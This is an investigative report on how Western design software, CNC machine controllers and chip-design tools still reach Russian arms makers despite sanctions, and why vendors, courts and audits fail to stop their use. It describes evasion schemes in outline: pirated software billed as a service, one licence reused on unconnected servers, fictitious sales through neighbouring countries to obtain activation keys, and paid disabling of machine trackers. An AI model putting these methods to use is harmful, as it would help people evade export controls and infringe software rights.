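The estimate of 10 to 15 years comes from someone trying to make a sale. Siemens can tie a licence file to one computer's hardware. If a plant's licence server breaks down, the plant may need a new file, which Siemens will no longer issue. Even a user with a genuine perpetual licence may then need a cracked copy.

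Large state customers bought these systems openly before the war. isicad, a Russian engineering software site, published an announcement that Khrunichev, a state-owned rocket maker, had chosen Siemens after an extensive evaluation. The pilot project combined the CAD program NX with Teamcenter. The published passage does not give the licence terms, but contracts of this size are a likely source of the software still running today.

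The PLM specialist said that distributors can also unlawfully reuse one licence in several factories if their production processes are unconnected, and a second specialist agreed that this was possible. A licence server counts only the seats it lends out itself, so two servers that never communicate will each accept the same licence, and the factories can together use more seats than it allows. The vendor could notice the duplicate only if both factories contacted it. Neither specialist named a factory that did this, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

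### Pirated software sold as a service

Dassault's website still referred to a Moscow office in 2024. A reporter who contacted it ended up speaking to IGA Technologies, a Russian IT company, where an employee recommended Dassault's PLM system, 3DEXPERIENCE. The employee said the paperwork would describe a service, because IGA sold no software and the program was "in fact, pirated". More than ten clients used the system on these terms, according to the employee.

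IGA began doing this after sanctions caused problems with licence keys. Some customers had paid for their software before the sanctions but never received the keys. This kept them from using the genuine product, but IGA then offered its clients a version that worked without the vendor's cooperation.

It is less clear whether this version was cracked or genuine. The employee also said that a partner in the Netherlands could access the software as an official Dassault partner. IStories identified the partner as Slik Solutions, formerly IGA Technologies. A Russian company, Implementa, owns most of it, and the Russian IGA owns a third of Implementa. IGA's clients may have received a cracked copy, which would mean that the technical check failed. Or the Dutch partner may have obtained genuine software and passed it on to them without permission. In that case the check may have worked, and the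 failure lay in Dassault's control of its partners and in the enforcement of the EU's export rules.

Describing the sale as a service helps conceal it, because someone who searches the client's accounts for an unlicensed Dassault product will find a contract for services. The label does not make the deal lawful under the EU ban, which also covers indirect supply and technical assistance.

IGA's employee said that Western technical support still answered the company's questions, although clients rarely needed it. An employee of Productive Technological Systems (PTS), which sells PTC's PLM software in Russia, said PTS solved most problems itself and could take critical ones to PTC. If these claims are true, withdrawing support failed because the vendors did not control, or did not check, who was asking. IStories does not report seeing any such request answered. The two vendors were also subject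 to different laws. The EU's deadline for ending assistance had passed when IStories published, but the US ban on support services took effect three months later, so PTC may still have been free to help Russian customers who were not under sanctions.

### Buyers in third countries

Machine tools are harder to keep running without the maker, because many will not start until the maker issues an activation key after delivery. An employee of Dalkos, a Russian equipment supplier, described using "fictitious sales" to get around this. On paper, a company in a neighbouring country buys the machine and receives the key. Dalkos then brings the machine to Russia and activates it at the client's plant. Reports of later faults also go through the intermediary, and the employee warned that a client who contacted the maker directly would expose the scheme.

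Buying through a front company gets around export rules and also secures the keys and support that the maker meant to withhold. This works only while the maker believes the machine is outside Russia. The Dalkos employee said the company turned down orders for machines with location tracking, because the maker would see that they were in Russia and activation would fail. Tracking is one of the few controls that a supplier admitted had lost it business. The employee also said that some very rich clients had found specialists who could disable the trackers, and the reporter found a firm offering to do so for 500,000 to 1 million roubles. *Blood on the Blueprints*, an article on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, also reports that Russian buyers had switched off trackers and broken access codes.

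The intermediary may also be an ordinary dealer that asks few questions. The Moscow Times' *Russian explosives plant obtains Siemens equipment despite sanctions* (2025), based on a Reuters investigation, quotes a representative of Huizhou Funn Tek, a Chinese company that lists Siemens as a partner. She said the company bought directly from Siemens without disclosing the final customer, but did not knowingly supply military producers. C4ADS (2024), an American research group, found two other channels for machine tools. Some Russian subsidiaries kept getting their foreign parents' products after the parents had supposedly left Russia, and independent Russian distributors imported new and used machines.

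Some users may not need an intermediary. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* cites an IStories report that Renishaw, a British maker of measuring equipment, let all its customers, including those under sanctions, install its software.

### The weapons makers on the client lists

IStories searched the suppliers' financial documents for arms makers. The lists for IGA and Dalkos are for 2023, and the PTS list is undated.

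| Supplier | Western products it handles | Arms makers among its clients |
|---|---|---|
| IGA Technologies | Dassault PLM | Dukhov institute (nuclear munitions), Raduga (missiles), Rubin (submarines), Kirov Plant Mayak (anti-aircraft missiles) |
| PTS | PTC PLM | Avionika (missiles and bombs), Dukhov institute (nuclear munitions), Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (munitions) |
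| Dalkos | Machine tools | Dubna Machine-Building Plant (drones), Uralvagonzavod (tanks), Obukhov State Plant (air defence) |

The documents are good evidence that these firms did business with the suppliers, but IStories does not report what each firm bought. C3D Labs (2026), a Russian maker of modelling components, announced that a company called IGA, apparently the same supplier, had licensed its components for use in IGA's own IT products. Rubin may therefore have paid IGA for a pirated PLM system, one of those products or an unrelated service. The Dukhov institute appears on two lists, but it could run both PLM systems, one or neither.

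There is no client list for PLM Ural, so the claim about closed Siemens systems in defence plants depends on statements by its employee and the specialist who agreed. *Exposing and Exploiting the Kremlin's Software Networks and Dependencies* (2024), published by the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions five months before the investigation, gives some support to the link between PTS and the arms industry. Its appendix on military industry lists PTS and Windchill, a PLM system from PTC.

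IStories tried to contact every company it named. PLM Ural replied that it had stopped selling licensed Siemens PLM software in 2022. This contradicts its employee's offer, unless the company meant only that it no longer made authorised sales. Trumpf, a German machine-tool maker whose components Dalkos had imported, said it complied with all sanctions and had left Russia in April 2024. It added that it could not speak for buyers who resold its products. Siemens, Dassault, PTC and the other resellers had not replied by publication.

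### Isolated design networks

Vendors can detect pirated copies only if the software gets a message back to them, and no message can leave an air-gapped network. A vendor therefore can't distinguish a design bureau with 500 cracked copies from one that has uninstalled the program.

Vendors cannot detect many of the customers that governments worry about most. Seravkin says that state-owned companies and their closest contractors make up over half of the market, and that many larger customers keep their designers offline. He told Interfax that small businesses take the risks of connecting to the internet much less seriously. The unlicensed users that a vendor can detect are therefore likely to be small private firms, and a fall in the number of reports from Russia might only mean that more customers had disconnected.

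Seravkin did not say what share of state-linked users isolate their designers, so his figure does not mean that half of Russia's engineering software is hidden. Some military work is also moving to firms that are less likely to isolate their designers. Kamil Galeev, founder of the research group Rhodus Intelligence, said in IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (April 2024) that state policy forces large military enterprises to subcontract to smaller companies. A small workshop whose design computer is online is still exposed to account checks and detection, even if its main customer is not.

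### The Rhodus study of missile plants

Outside researchers can sometimes find out which tools a factory uses when the vendor cannot. Rhodus Intelligence examined the equipment of 28 Russian producers of ballistic, cruise, anti-ship and air defence missiles. The economic historian Adam Tooze explains in *How Russia makes missiles* that the researchers identified machines in the background of television reports, including one from the Titan-Barrikady works in Volgograd. They also read job advertisements, which name the tools a machine operator must know how to use.

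They found that Russia depended heavily on Western, especially European, computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools. The Soviet Union had built such machines in large numbers, but the industry collapsed in the 1990s and its skilled workers dispersed. According to IStories, training a skilled machinist took 10 to 15 years, while training a CNC operator takes about one. From the early 2000s, Russia therefore imported the most advanced machines it could get.

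Siemens was particularly important because it sold fully integrated manufacturing systems. A plant could draw a part in Siemens software, manage the design in Teamcenter and cut the part on a machine with a Siemens controller. This left fewer decisions to inexperienced staff but made any single Siemens product hard to replace. Equipment from the Japanese company Fanuc was also common. Rhodus found it in 16 missile plants, including Raduga and Obukhov, which also appear among the clients of IGA and Dalkos.

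The dependence was uneven, since the machining equipment was particularly modern while many of the presses and forges were upgraded Cold War machines. Tooze considers the older equipment less of a handicap than it sounds because forging technology has advanced slowly.

Vendors and governments cannot easily dismiss television footage and advertisements, because the plants produced much of this evidence themselves and for other purposes. It establishes that a plant has a type of machine, but not how many it has or whether the software on them has a valid licence. A machine shown on television in 2023 may have arrived legally ten years earlier.

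Later job advertisements suggest that the plants still use this equipment. In 2024 the missile designer MITT told applicants that it used Fanuc, Siemens and Heidenhain systems, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian producers of Oreshnik supermissile used western tools*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian weapons manufacturer found to be using German machinery for missile production* (2025) cites a job posting in which the missile maker Novator named lathes from the German companies GDW and Weiler.

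### Siemens and Fanuc controllers in new machines

Siemens and Fanuc may sell controllers, the computers that steer machine tools, to a Chinese builder that installs them in its own machines. The finished machines count as Chinese, and China has not joined the sanctions. Export rules still bar the two companies from supplying Russia, but they sell to the Chinese builder, and a Russian distributor can buy the machines from that builder or from a later dealer.

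In *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (2026), Steblivskyi and Liemienov followed this trade through Promoil, a Russian distributor under US sanctions since 2023. Promoil sold its machines under the brands SOLEX and STANZA, which hardly appear outside Russian-language websites. In 2024 the company published 14 video interviews with satisfied clients. Some of the machines in the videos still had their makers' logos, covered with sheets of paper or blurred in editing. The investigators compared models and traced the machines to the Chinese companies NEWAY and TAIKAN and the Taiwanese company AKIRA SEIKI. Most had Fanuc controllers, and two had Siemens ones. Nearly all the machines in Promoil's February 2025 catalogue came with a Fanuc or Siemens controller.

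The investigators work for StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, and got some of their documents from the Ukrainian armed forces, so they are not neutral. However, Promoil published the videos, so anyone can check them. A more serious limitation is that none of the clients the article describes from the videos is a missile factory. They make truck components, aerospace tooling and gearboxes, and several supply arms makers. Promoil's commercial proposals list Uralvagonzavod and the Kalashnikov Concern as partners, but do not establish which machines went to them.

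Direct deliveries are better documented in the case of Priminer, a German-Chinese machine builder. The German newspaper Die Zeit obtained a client list and correspondence from the company. According to The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions*, part of the air defence group Almaz-Antey received a Priminer machine with a Siemens controller in December 2023. A drone maker and a producer of missile components also received machines that year. All three were already under US and EU sanctions. After the US sanctioned Priminer's Russian company in February 2024, a dealer's employee wrote that deliveries would continue under the name "Evolution", and 17 renamed machines went to Burevestnik, a maker of artillery guns. Lawyers for Priminer's German division said that it had broken no sanctions or export laws and had no legal connection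 to the Russian company.

Siemens confirmed that it supplied Priminer in Germany and China. It said its Chinese partner had given it contractual guarantees and declarations about the end users, and that it had opened an internal review. It told StateWatch that it had delivered no sanctioned goods to Russia, but could not always rule out that products got there without its knowledge. Fanuc said in StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* that it required clients to commit in writing not to supply Russia. It declined to discuss NEWAY or AKIRA SEIKI, citing confidentiality. These guarantees and commitments depend on the buyer's honesty, and neither company described a way to locate a controller after selling it.

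### Whether the dependence is a choke point

Several analysts argue that the West could use this dependence to slow Russian arms production. In January 2024, the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions saw a limited time to act, because Russia was replacing Western software, though slowly. It wanted vendors to end all updates and support and to check their customers as thoroughly as banks do. It also proposed comparing exports to each country with pre-war demand to detect purchases on Russia's behalf. This might expose a sudden rise in sales to a small neighbour of Russia, but it would be much less useful in China, where thousands of firms legitimately buy Siemens and Fanuc controllers and a few diverted orders would hardly change the total.

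RUSI (2024), a British defence think tank, lists software, machine tools and spare parts among the targets for disrupting Russian arms production. StateWatch calls the controller makers the only point of leverage, since sanctions do not cover the Chinese supply chains.

Galeev's version of the argument depends on remote access. He told IStories that a huge number of manufacturers can see their machines in real time and that many hold back the activation keys. In IStories' translation, he expected a critical moment for Russia's machines "if there is an attack on the software". Eurasia Daily Monitor translates the same remark as a prediction about sanctions on software. Unlike a sanction, which stops the next update or key, an attack could disable a machine that already works. An attack over the internet would need a connection, which a careful operator can remove. Galeev thought that Russia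 could continue the war for "quite a long time" without further deliveries of machinery. He proposed making manufacturers disclose what monitoring functions and software their machines in Russia have, or face heavy fines and prosecution.

Production has meanwhile grown. The Votkinsk plant, where Rhodus found Fanuc equipment, hired thousands of workers, put up new buildings and brought in advanced machinery to make more missiles, the Kyiv Independent reports. Kupol in Izhevsk, another plant on the Fanuc list, made 2,000 attack drones of one type in 2024 and expected to make more than 6,000 in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*. The drones are weaker evidence, because the increase depended on Chinese engines and a simple drone needs less precise machining than a ballistic missile. A second RUSI study, republished by The Republic of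 Agora (2024), concluded that the West had struggled to measurably restrict the whole industry's growth with its controls.

The growth is strong evidence against the idea that ending updates and support would stop arms production. It is weaker evidence about harsher measures, since there is no public record of a vendor disabling working machines in a Russian arms plant. Output might also have grown faster with full access to Western software. By July 2026, Golts (2026) judged in *Russia's military-industrial complex* that the existing system of arms production had reached its peak, but the reasons he gave were nearly exhausted Soviet stockpiles and the need for specialised plants. In *Red Star Rising*, Connolly (2026) expects Russia to equip a large army by 2030 without a broad improvement in quality, and considers the durability of foreign-enabled supply chains one of three decisive uncertainties.

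Restricting design software is a poor way to constrain a plant that already has a working copy. The software does not wear out, it costs almost nothing to duplicate, and an old version stays useful to a missile designer for years. Restricting controllers offers more leverage because every new machine needs one and old machines break. The deliveries through China show that Russia can replace some of the Western machine tools it is using up, so Chatham House, a British research institute, goes too far in arguing that sanctions prevent this. Russia clearly still wants more than it can easily get, though. In May 2026 a senior officer of the Swedish Security Service told Fortune that Russia was putting "serious effort" into acquiring advanced machine tools.

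Russian arms makers also treat the controllers as a weakness. Steblivskyi and Liemienov obtained documents in which Almaz-Antey companies discuss making spare parts for Western machines and replacing the Siemens controllers inside them. In May 2026 a plant in Ulyanovsk that once belonged to the machine-tool maker DMG Mori exhibited copies of two Western machines with Russian controllers. If such controllers work well and Russia can make enough of them, Siemens and Fanuc will lose much of their leverage. Many buyers still prefer Fanuc's controllers. One of Promoil's clients said it chose Fanuc because more specialists were available and existing staff were easier to train.

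## Why courts and audits do not reach these users

A vendor that cannot stop a pirated copy from running can still try to make the user pay for it. Ansys has done this on a large scale in the United States. The method depends mainly on internet providers and judges, and a vendor pursuing a Russian arms maker cannot count on either.

### From a detected copy to a payment

In February 2023 Ansys sued 213 unnamed users of its simulation software in a federal court in Texas. Vondran Legal, a law firm that defends such users, reprints much of the complaint in its *Attorney Steve® Software Litigation Update*. Ansys builds a detection program into its software. A vendor can design such a program by studying the cracked copies on piracy websites, working out how they get past the licence check, and defining patterns that a genuine copy should never show, such as one serial number running on many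 computers. When a copy fits a pattern, the program reports the copy's version and serial number and the computer's name, hardware address and internet address.

These details do not identify a person. The internet provider can match the address to a subscriber, but it usually requires a court order and keeps its logs only for a limited time. In a similar suit Ansys filed in October 2022, the Texas court let the company demand records from the provider Comcast.

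Once the vendor has identified a user, it can demand money. Vondran Legal reported in October 2023 that Ansys was demanding more than $200,000 to $500,000 to settle. Vondran makes its money from users who fear such demands, so its figures may lean towards the worst cases. But refusing to pay can also be expensive. In December 2025 a Québec court ordered a defendant to pay more than $1.4 million in profits to Dassault's SolidWorks company, according to Gowling WLG (2026), the law firm that won the case.

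### Where the process fails in Russia

If a missile plant in the Urals runs pirated Ansys software on offline computers, Ansys never receives the software's report of unlicensed use. If one of the computers does connect, its IP address will probably belong to a Russian internet provider, and a judge in Texas can't make that provider hand over its logs. Ansys might still recognise the plant from the computer's name or from an IP address registered to the plant.

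Vendors usually settle by selling the user genuine licences, but EU and US rules now forbid them to supply many of these programs to Russian companies. Even a Russian firm that wanted to settle this way often could not. A vendor's right to audit a customer's computers comes from the licence contract, which the user of a cracked copy may never have signed. An arms maker is also very unlikely to let foreign auditors into its design bureau.

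The vendor's remaining option is a lawsuit, which it would have to bring in Russia because a judgment from Texas or Dublin is of little use against a company with no assets abroad. *Beijing IP Court Awards Dassault 20 Million RMB* reports that a Beijing court awarded Dassault 20 million yuan in 2023, so political hostility alone does not make such a suit hopeless. The prospects in Russia depend on how its law treats unlicensed use and on whether anyone enforces that law for a vendor that has left the country.

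### The proposal to cancel liability

In early March 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported on an emergency plan circulating among Russian state agencies. Mitchell's *Russia to Legalize Software Piracy* translates the main passages. The plan would have cancelled criminal and administrative liability for unlicensed software whose owners came from countries supporting sanctions. It also proposed compulsory licences for software, databases and chip layouts. Such licences officially permit use against the owner's wishes, normally for a fee.

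Experts told Kommersant that this could soften the effect of Microsoft, IBM and Oracle leaving for a while, but that much of their important software ran on subscriptions, which the vendors would block anyway. A change in Russian law could make it lawful to use a working copy of AutoCAD, but it could not restore access to a closed Autodesk account.

Russian software companies objected at once. Their associations wrote to the digital ministry that legalising unlicensed foreign programs would make those programs free, while customers would still have to pay for Russian ones. Russian developers would then have to compete with free products that engineers already knew. *Software is not to be pirated in Russia* (Maltsev, 2022) reports the letter and says that by 11 March, a week after the Kommersant article, the ministry had made clear that no such law was under consideration. The timing suggests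 that the letter influenced the ministry, though the plan's source was anonymous and the idea may never have had much support.

### The bills on compulsory licences

In August 2022 a member of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, introduced a narrower measure. According to Morgan Lewis' *Russia Considers Introducing Compulsory Licensing for Copyrights*, a Russian customer could ask a court for a compulsory licence if a company from an "unfriendly" state had terminated its existing one. The customer would keep paying the fee in the old contract. The court would grant the licence unless the owner proved that it had valid reasons for ending the contract. The bill covered films, music and books as well as software, and would apply retroactively from 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion.

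A revised bill was due in the Duma in February 2023. *Russian companies are to obtain the rights to use foreign software* (2023), a report from the newspaper Vedomosti on the website of the law firm Zuykov and partners, describes two procedures. A former customer would have to tell the court that the vendor had left Russia and that the product had no Russian equivalent. A company that had never held a licence would have to justify its need for the product, and its fees would go into a special rouble account.

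The condition about Russian equivalents partly met the software companies' objection. It would have weakened an AutoCAD user's case, because Nanosoft sells a direct substitute, while a carmaker with a foreign PLM system would have had a stronger case. Sergey Zuykov, the law firm's managing partner, expected a typical case to take one and a half to two years, because Russian courts must notify the foreign owner before each hearing.

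Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Bill 184016-8 including requirement for compulsory licensing for copyrights* dates the August bill's rejection to 12 May 2023. The Russian legal scholar Sergeeva (2023) writes in *Использование интеллектуальной собственности без согласия правообладателя* that the bill found no support and went back to its sponsor to be brought into line with the constitution and the Duma's rules, so deputies may never have voted on its merits.

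By October 2023 a second bill was before the Duma. It would have let the government, rather than the courts, set the procedure for using foreign works without permission and for paying their owners. It is unclear whether this bill grew out of the January revision. Sergeeva thought its drafters may have copied Belarus, where such a law took effect in January 2023. Belarusian users may run programs whose owners are on an official list, and they pay the fee to the patent office. If the owner does not collect the money within three years, it goes to the state budget.

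Russia does not seem to have done the same. In May 2025 Seravkin still called Autodesk's former customers de facto "pirates", which would make little sense if parliament had given them a licence.

Nikolay Komlev, who runs an association of Russian computer companies, told Vedomosti that suppliers who have left Russia will not sue Russian companies for using their software, so those companies will go unpunished with or without a new law.

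### Patents are a separate matter

Russia does have compulsory licences for patents, which are easy to confuse with the failed bills. Copyright protects a program's code against copying, while a patent protects an invention, such as a new type of pump valve, even against someone who invents it independently. Article 1360 of the Civil Code lets the government authorise the use of a patented invention without the owner's consent. An amendment drafted by FAS Russia, the competition authority, extended this to emergencies that threaten life and health, with compensation for the owner, according to the agency's *The State Duma Approved Draft Law That Empowers the Government*.

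The confusion comes partly from the March 2022 plan, which proposed extending Article 1360 to software. Later proposals kept to patents. B1's *New draft law on compulsory patent licenses* (2025) describes a January 2025 bill that would let many more agencies issue compulsory licences and would add economic development to the permitted grounds, but the bill covers only inventions, utility models and industrial designs. Pepeliaev Group's *Restrictions and measures of state support for business* (2026) describes another draft, under which a specialised court would hear compulsory licence cases from January 2027. That draft would not change the kinds of work a licence can cover. A licence under Article 1360 might allow a Russian factory to make a patented valve, but not to copy the Ansys program it used to test the design.

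### Unlicensed use is still a crime

Large-scale unlicensed use remains a crime under Article 146 of Russia's Criminal Code. A law published on 2 December 2026 raises the maximum fine from 200,000 to 1 million roubles (about $12,000) and takes effect ten days after publication, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reports. The law changes 35 articles on various economic crimes and isn't aimed specifically at piracy, but a government that wanted to legalise unlicensed software could easily have left this fine alone. Courts can impose up to six years in prison in the largest cases. Companies also face administrative fines and civil claims of up to 5 million roubles.

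Prosecutors do use the article. In September 2026 a Moscow resident was facing up to six years in prison for distributing a television series on Telegram, according to CNews' *Москвича хотят посадить на шесть лет за то, что выложил в Telegram* (2026). However, the series was Russian, and he is accused of distributing copies, which prosecutors treat differently from an engineer using a pirated copy.

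Before the war, foreign software owners could enforce their copyrights in Russian courts. Softpedia's *Russian Engineer Sentenced for Installing Pirate Software* reports that a computer dealer in Rostov-on-Don was sentenced to a year in jail for installing unlicensed Microsoft and Autodesk programs on clients' machines. In early 2019 a court ordered a defendant to pay more than $40,000 just for storing unlicensed software on a computer, and the appeal court agreed, according to Managing IP's *Russia: Storing software is infringement*.

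Russian courts still protected foreign companies shortly after the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 a regional court in Lipetsk largely upheld the conviction of a man who had bypassed the protection on Sony game consoles and sold one of them. A month later, another Lipetsk court convicted a man who had played unlicensed games on a console that someone else had modified. Both men faced charges of computer crime, not copyright infringement, for things they had done in 2019 and 2020.

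In April 2024, the Supreme Court found serious legal errors in the first case. In April 2025, it ordered a new appeal in the second because the lower courts had not shown how installing games on an already modified console amounted to deliberately blocking information. An engineer who opens a program that somebody else cracked might be able to use the same argument against a computer crime charge, though it would not help with copyright.

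There seems to be no public record since 2022 of an engineering software vendor that left Russia winning damages there, or of anyone being prosecuted there for using such a vendor's programs. A few small cases may have gone unnoticed. A win against a large industrial company would be harder to miss, partly because Nanosoft and its competitors would have every reason to mention it to hesitant customers.

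Russian software owners are using the courts more. www1.ru's *The number of lawsuits between IT companies and businesses has grown* (2024) reports a 30% rise in these lawsuits over 2023. Some concerned programs that customers kept using after their licences had ended. One law firm had claimed about 300 million roubles for unlicensed use in the previous year. A Russian company with a lapsed licence can therefore be taken to court when the vendor is present in Russia to sue.

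Russian customers have sued departed foreign companies, including IBM, Dell, HP and Microsoft, to recover advance payments for technical support that the companies stopped providing. By the end of 2023, courts had awarded the customers more than 4.7 billion roubles, according to Lidings' *The Withdrawal from The Russian Market Has Resulted in Multimillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. In one case against HP, the judges noted that the company's founder came from an "unfriendly" state and that HP had stopped work for political reasons. These were ordinary claims for undelivered services, and customers might have won many of them in any country. But a vendor considering suing a Russian steelmaker for unlicensed use would have to expect a counterclaim of this kind.

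### Pressure from the Russian state

Some Russian users do feel pressure to give up Western software, mostly from their own government. The strictest rules apply to critical information infrastructure, the computer systems and networks that the economy, the state or public safety depends on. On 30 March 2022, less than four weeks after Kommersant wrote about legalising foreign software, a presidential decree barred many state-linked buyers from purchasing foreign software for the most important of these systems without official approval.

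A further law took effect on 1 March 2026. Maksimenko and Polevaya (2026), lawyers at the firm KKMP, explain that it requires software in critical infrastructure to appear in one of two official registers, one for Russian commercial programs and the other for programs that Russian organisations wrote for their own use. For the most important systems, buyers must give priority to a third category of "trusted" software.

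The conditions for registration address the ways a vendor can cut a customer off, and the officials who wrote them evidently took Western control over licence keys and updates seriously. The owner of a program written for internal use must keep in Russia the equipment that activates and manages its licences. Trusted software may update itself only from servers in Russia and only with the user's consent, and its makers must fix known security flaws within 30 days.

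These rules keep foreign software, such as Siemens's, out of the register whether the copy is paid for or cracked. A plant that replaces its cracked Siemens program because of them does so because the program is foreign, not because the copy infringes Siemens's rights.

www1.ru's *Russian Companies Must Switch to Domestic Software by 2028* reports that owners of the most important systems must move to Russian software by 1 January 2028, but can get extensions until December 2030 if they have objective reasons. A separate deadline of 1 January 2030 applies to trusted combinations of hardware and software. An association of Russian developers estimated that only 40 to 45% of the organisations concerned had switched by the end of 2025. Citing Kommersant, www1.ru quotes Sergey Kudryashov of Strategy Partners as saying that Russian products are in short supply in areas including engineering software.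 That shortage seems likely to qualify as an objective reason for an extension.

The digital ministry is drafting turnover-based fines for companies that miss the deadline. These could hurt a company far more than a 1-million-rouble fine for copyright infringement, but the ministry has not settled the amounts. It also wants to punish companies that are late to classify their systems as critical, presumably because unclassified systems escape the rules. Some engineering software may escape the rules too. An arms maker may run some systems that clearly count as critical, but a CAD program on a subcontractor's computer may not be part of any of them.

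Carmakers may instead be rewarded for spending on Russian engineering software. Factories in Russia earn points for local production, which they need to meet the requirements for Russian-made goods. Under the ministry's draft of October 2026, as SecurityLab describes it, a carmaker's spending on developing, buying or updating such software would count towards its research and development points from January 2028. The government has not adopted the draft. As described, it would reward the spending whether or not engineers used the software.

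### Toleration without legalisation

Russia has not legalised the unlicensed use of Western engineering software. Each proposal to do so appears to have failed, and the criminal penalties remain. But the state tolerates it in practice, and companies that keep running AutoCAD or NX without permission seem to face no consequences from Russian courts if the vendor has left Russia.

It is harder to tell how deliberate this is. Some of it clearly has political support. In March 2023 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called on people to spread pirated copies of Western works online to bankrupt their owners. IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement*, a submission from American copyright industries, describes a "disturbing trend" in which the Russian government ignores the rights of companies that have withdrawn. IIPA was asking Washington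 to keep Russia on a list of the worst offenders, so it had reason to put the matter strongly. Washington kept Russia on the list, according to *Vietnam Could Face Section 301 Probe over IPR Concerns*, but this can't add much to the sanctions already in place.

Komlev's explanation does not depend on any government policy, because the authorities never have to decide whether to protect a vendor if none complains. Someone has to bring a civil claim, and a criminal case is much easier to build with the rights holder's help. Sony had a representative at the Lipetsk trial, whereas Autodesk liquidated its Russian company in 2023.

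A vendor that returned to Russia would find copyright law largely unchanged and could try to claim compensation for years of unlicensed use. A housing developer that hopes to buy from Autodesk again therefore has some reason to worry, but a missile maker has far less. To pursue the missile maker, the vendor would need a Russian court or prosecutor to act against a wartime arms supplier on behalf of a company from a hostile country.

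## Chip design software in Russia and China

Vendors of chip design (EDA) software have a protection against piracy that makers of CAD programs lack. Almost any machine shop can work from a drawing made with a cracked CAD program, but a chip can only be made in a specialised factory, and its designer needs that factory's files to design it. How much this protects vendors depends on whether the factory has any reason to help them.

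### Why the factory matters

The files make up the process design kit. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), a report for the American think tank CSIS, describes the kit as a library of predefined components. The factory supplies the kit, and EDA vendors work closely with the factory to build it into their programs. Factories do not give these kits to everyone. *Формирование подходов к разработке отечественных САПР СБИС* (Dozhdev, Kuzmenko, Safronov and colleagues, 2025), an article by Russian industry ministry officials and academics, says that factories often treat the kits as trade secrets.

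To have a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, a designer first gets TSMC's kit for the chosen process. The EDA program uses the kit to turn the circuit into a layout and check it against the factory's rules. The designer then sends the factory the layout file and the results of that check. *Доверенный и контролируемый маршрут проектирования сложно-функциональных СБИС* (Bobkov and Evlampiev, 2023), a Russian paper on designing complex chips, describes this last step. The factory is likely to notice if the designer used outdated rules.

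Factories revise their kits as they improve a process, and a new kit may need a newer version of the program. A cracked copy stays at one version, so a pirate often needs a newly cracked program as well as the new kit, several times during one project. Old software can also produce a worse chip. Bobkov and Evlampiev say that moving to a new version can change a chip's area or speed by up to 10%.

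A factory would find it harder to spot a missing licence than an outdated kit, because a cracked program with the current kit may produce the same layout file as a licensed one. The finished chip doesn't show the difference either. In *How did Huawei design its Kirin 9000S chip without American EDA tools?*, an article for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Lin quotes Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, who said that nobody could tell from looking at a Huawei chip how the company had got its design software.

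### Estimates of how well this works

In *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Richardson and Aarne tried to estimate how much protection the kits provide. They compared claims by four Chinese writers and concluded that factories update their kits about once a month on average, with intervals ranging from a few weeks to about three months. At the monthly rate, a project of 12 to 24 months would go through 12 to 24 versions.

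Richardson and Aarne also estimated that individuals, without a company's resources, can pirate design software only for chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older. TSMC introduced its 28-nanometre process in 2011. Software for newer generations changes more often, so a pirate has to crack it more often. They thought that an organisation with Huawei's resources might still be able to pirate it.

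The evidence for these estimates is weak. The four writers posted on Chinese forums and similar sites, and none of their claims comes from a factory's own release records. One writer called cracking EDA software "meaningless", but several lawsuits suggest that this is too strong. Some of the writers say that a kit update checks the customer's software licence. If that check runs on the designer's computer, a skilled cracker could attack it like any other licence check. The factory's decision about who gets the kit is much harder to get around. The general mechanism is credible because the Russian papers, like Reinsch and Junusova, describe the same dependence on the factory, but the monthly rate and the 28-nanometre limit are best read as informed guesses.

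Richardson and Aarne tried to explain how Huawei designed an advanced chip in 2023 despite US export controls. They considered hacking the least likely explanation, because Huawei sells products abroad, where a vendor could sue it. They thought Huawei had more likely used a loophole, such as a long contract signed before the controls took effect. In their view, Chinese companies most often get around the controls through shell companies and other intermediaries, which a buyer can set up in days but regulators may take years to shut down.

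### When the factory is state-linked

The kit protects the vendor only if the factory cares about licences. TSMC works with the large American EDA vendors and has many American customers, so it has good reasons to turn a pirate away. A sanctioned factory has much less to lose. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and its customer Huawei are both on the US Entity List. SMIC could give Huawei the current kit without asking about licences, or keep supporting an old version for a customer whose software no longer receives updates. There seems to be no public evidence that SMIC does either, but nothing in how the kits work would prevent it.

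A cooperative factory still can't replace everything the vendor did. Dozhdev and colleagues write that foreign EDA vendors no longer support the manufacturing processes Russia is now setting up. The factory's engineers must make the design kit work with whatever version of the Western software their customers have, and test it themselves. This is probably manageable for an old process that rarely changes, but for a new one it could take years and produce many failed chips.

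The kits protect well against a pirate who wants TSMC to make an advanced chip, but much less against a state that has its own factory and can accept older technology.

### Cracked copies in Chinese companies

When the US restricted sales of EDA software to China in May 2025, the Financial Times reported that smaller Chinese companies were using pirated software from Synopsys and other American vendors. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard*, an analyst told the newspaper that the software was easy to hack, and that this was one reason demand for it in China had lagged behind the growth of the chip industry.

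The forum writers were talking about a different problem, so this doesn't contradict them. A company may easily get a cracked program running but still struggle to get a modern chip made with it. Tom's Hardware's summary of the newspaper's account gives neither the number of companies nor the generations of chips they design.

*Synopsys, Inc. v. InnoGrit, Corp*, an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Synopsys' allegations against a chip company with offices in San Jose and Shanghai. In January 2017 InnoGrit signed a licence to use Synopsys software at a Shanghai address. Synopsys ties each licence key to particular computers, and it alleged that from about May 2017 InnoGrit disguised at least 15 computers in San Jose as licensed ones and used the software there thousands of times.

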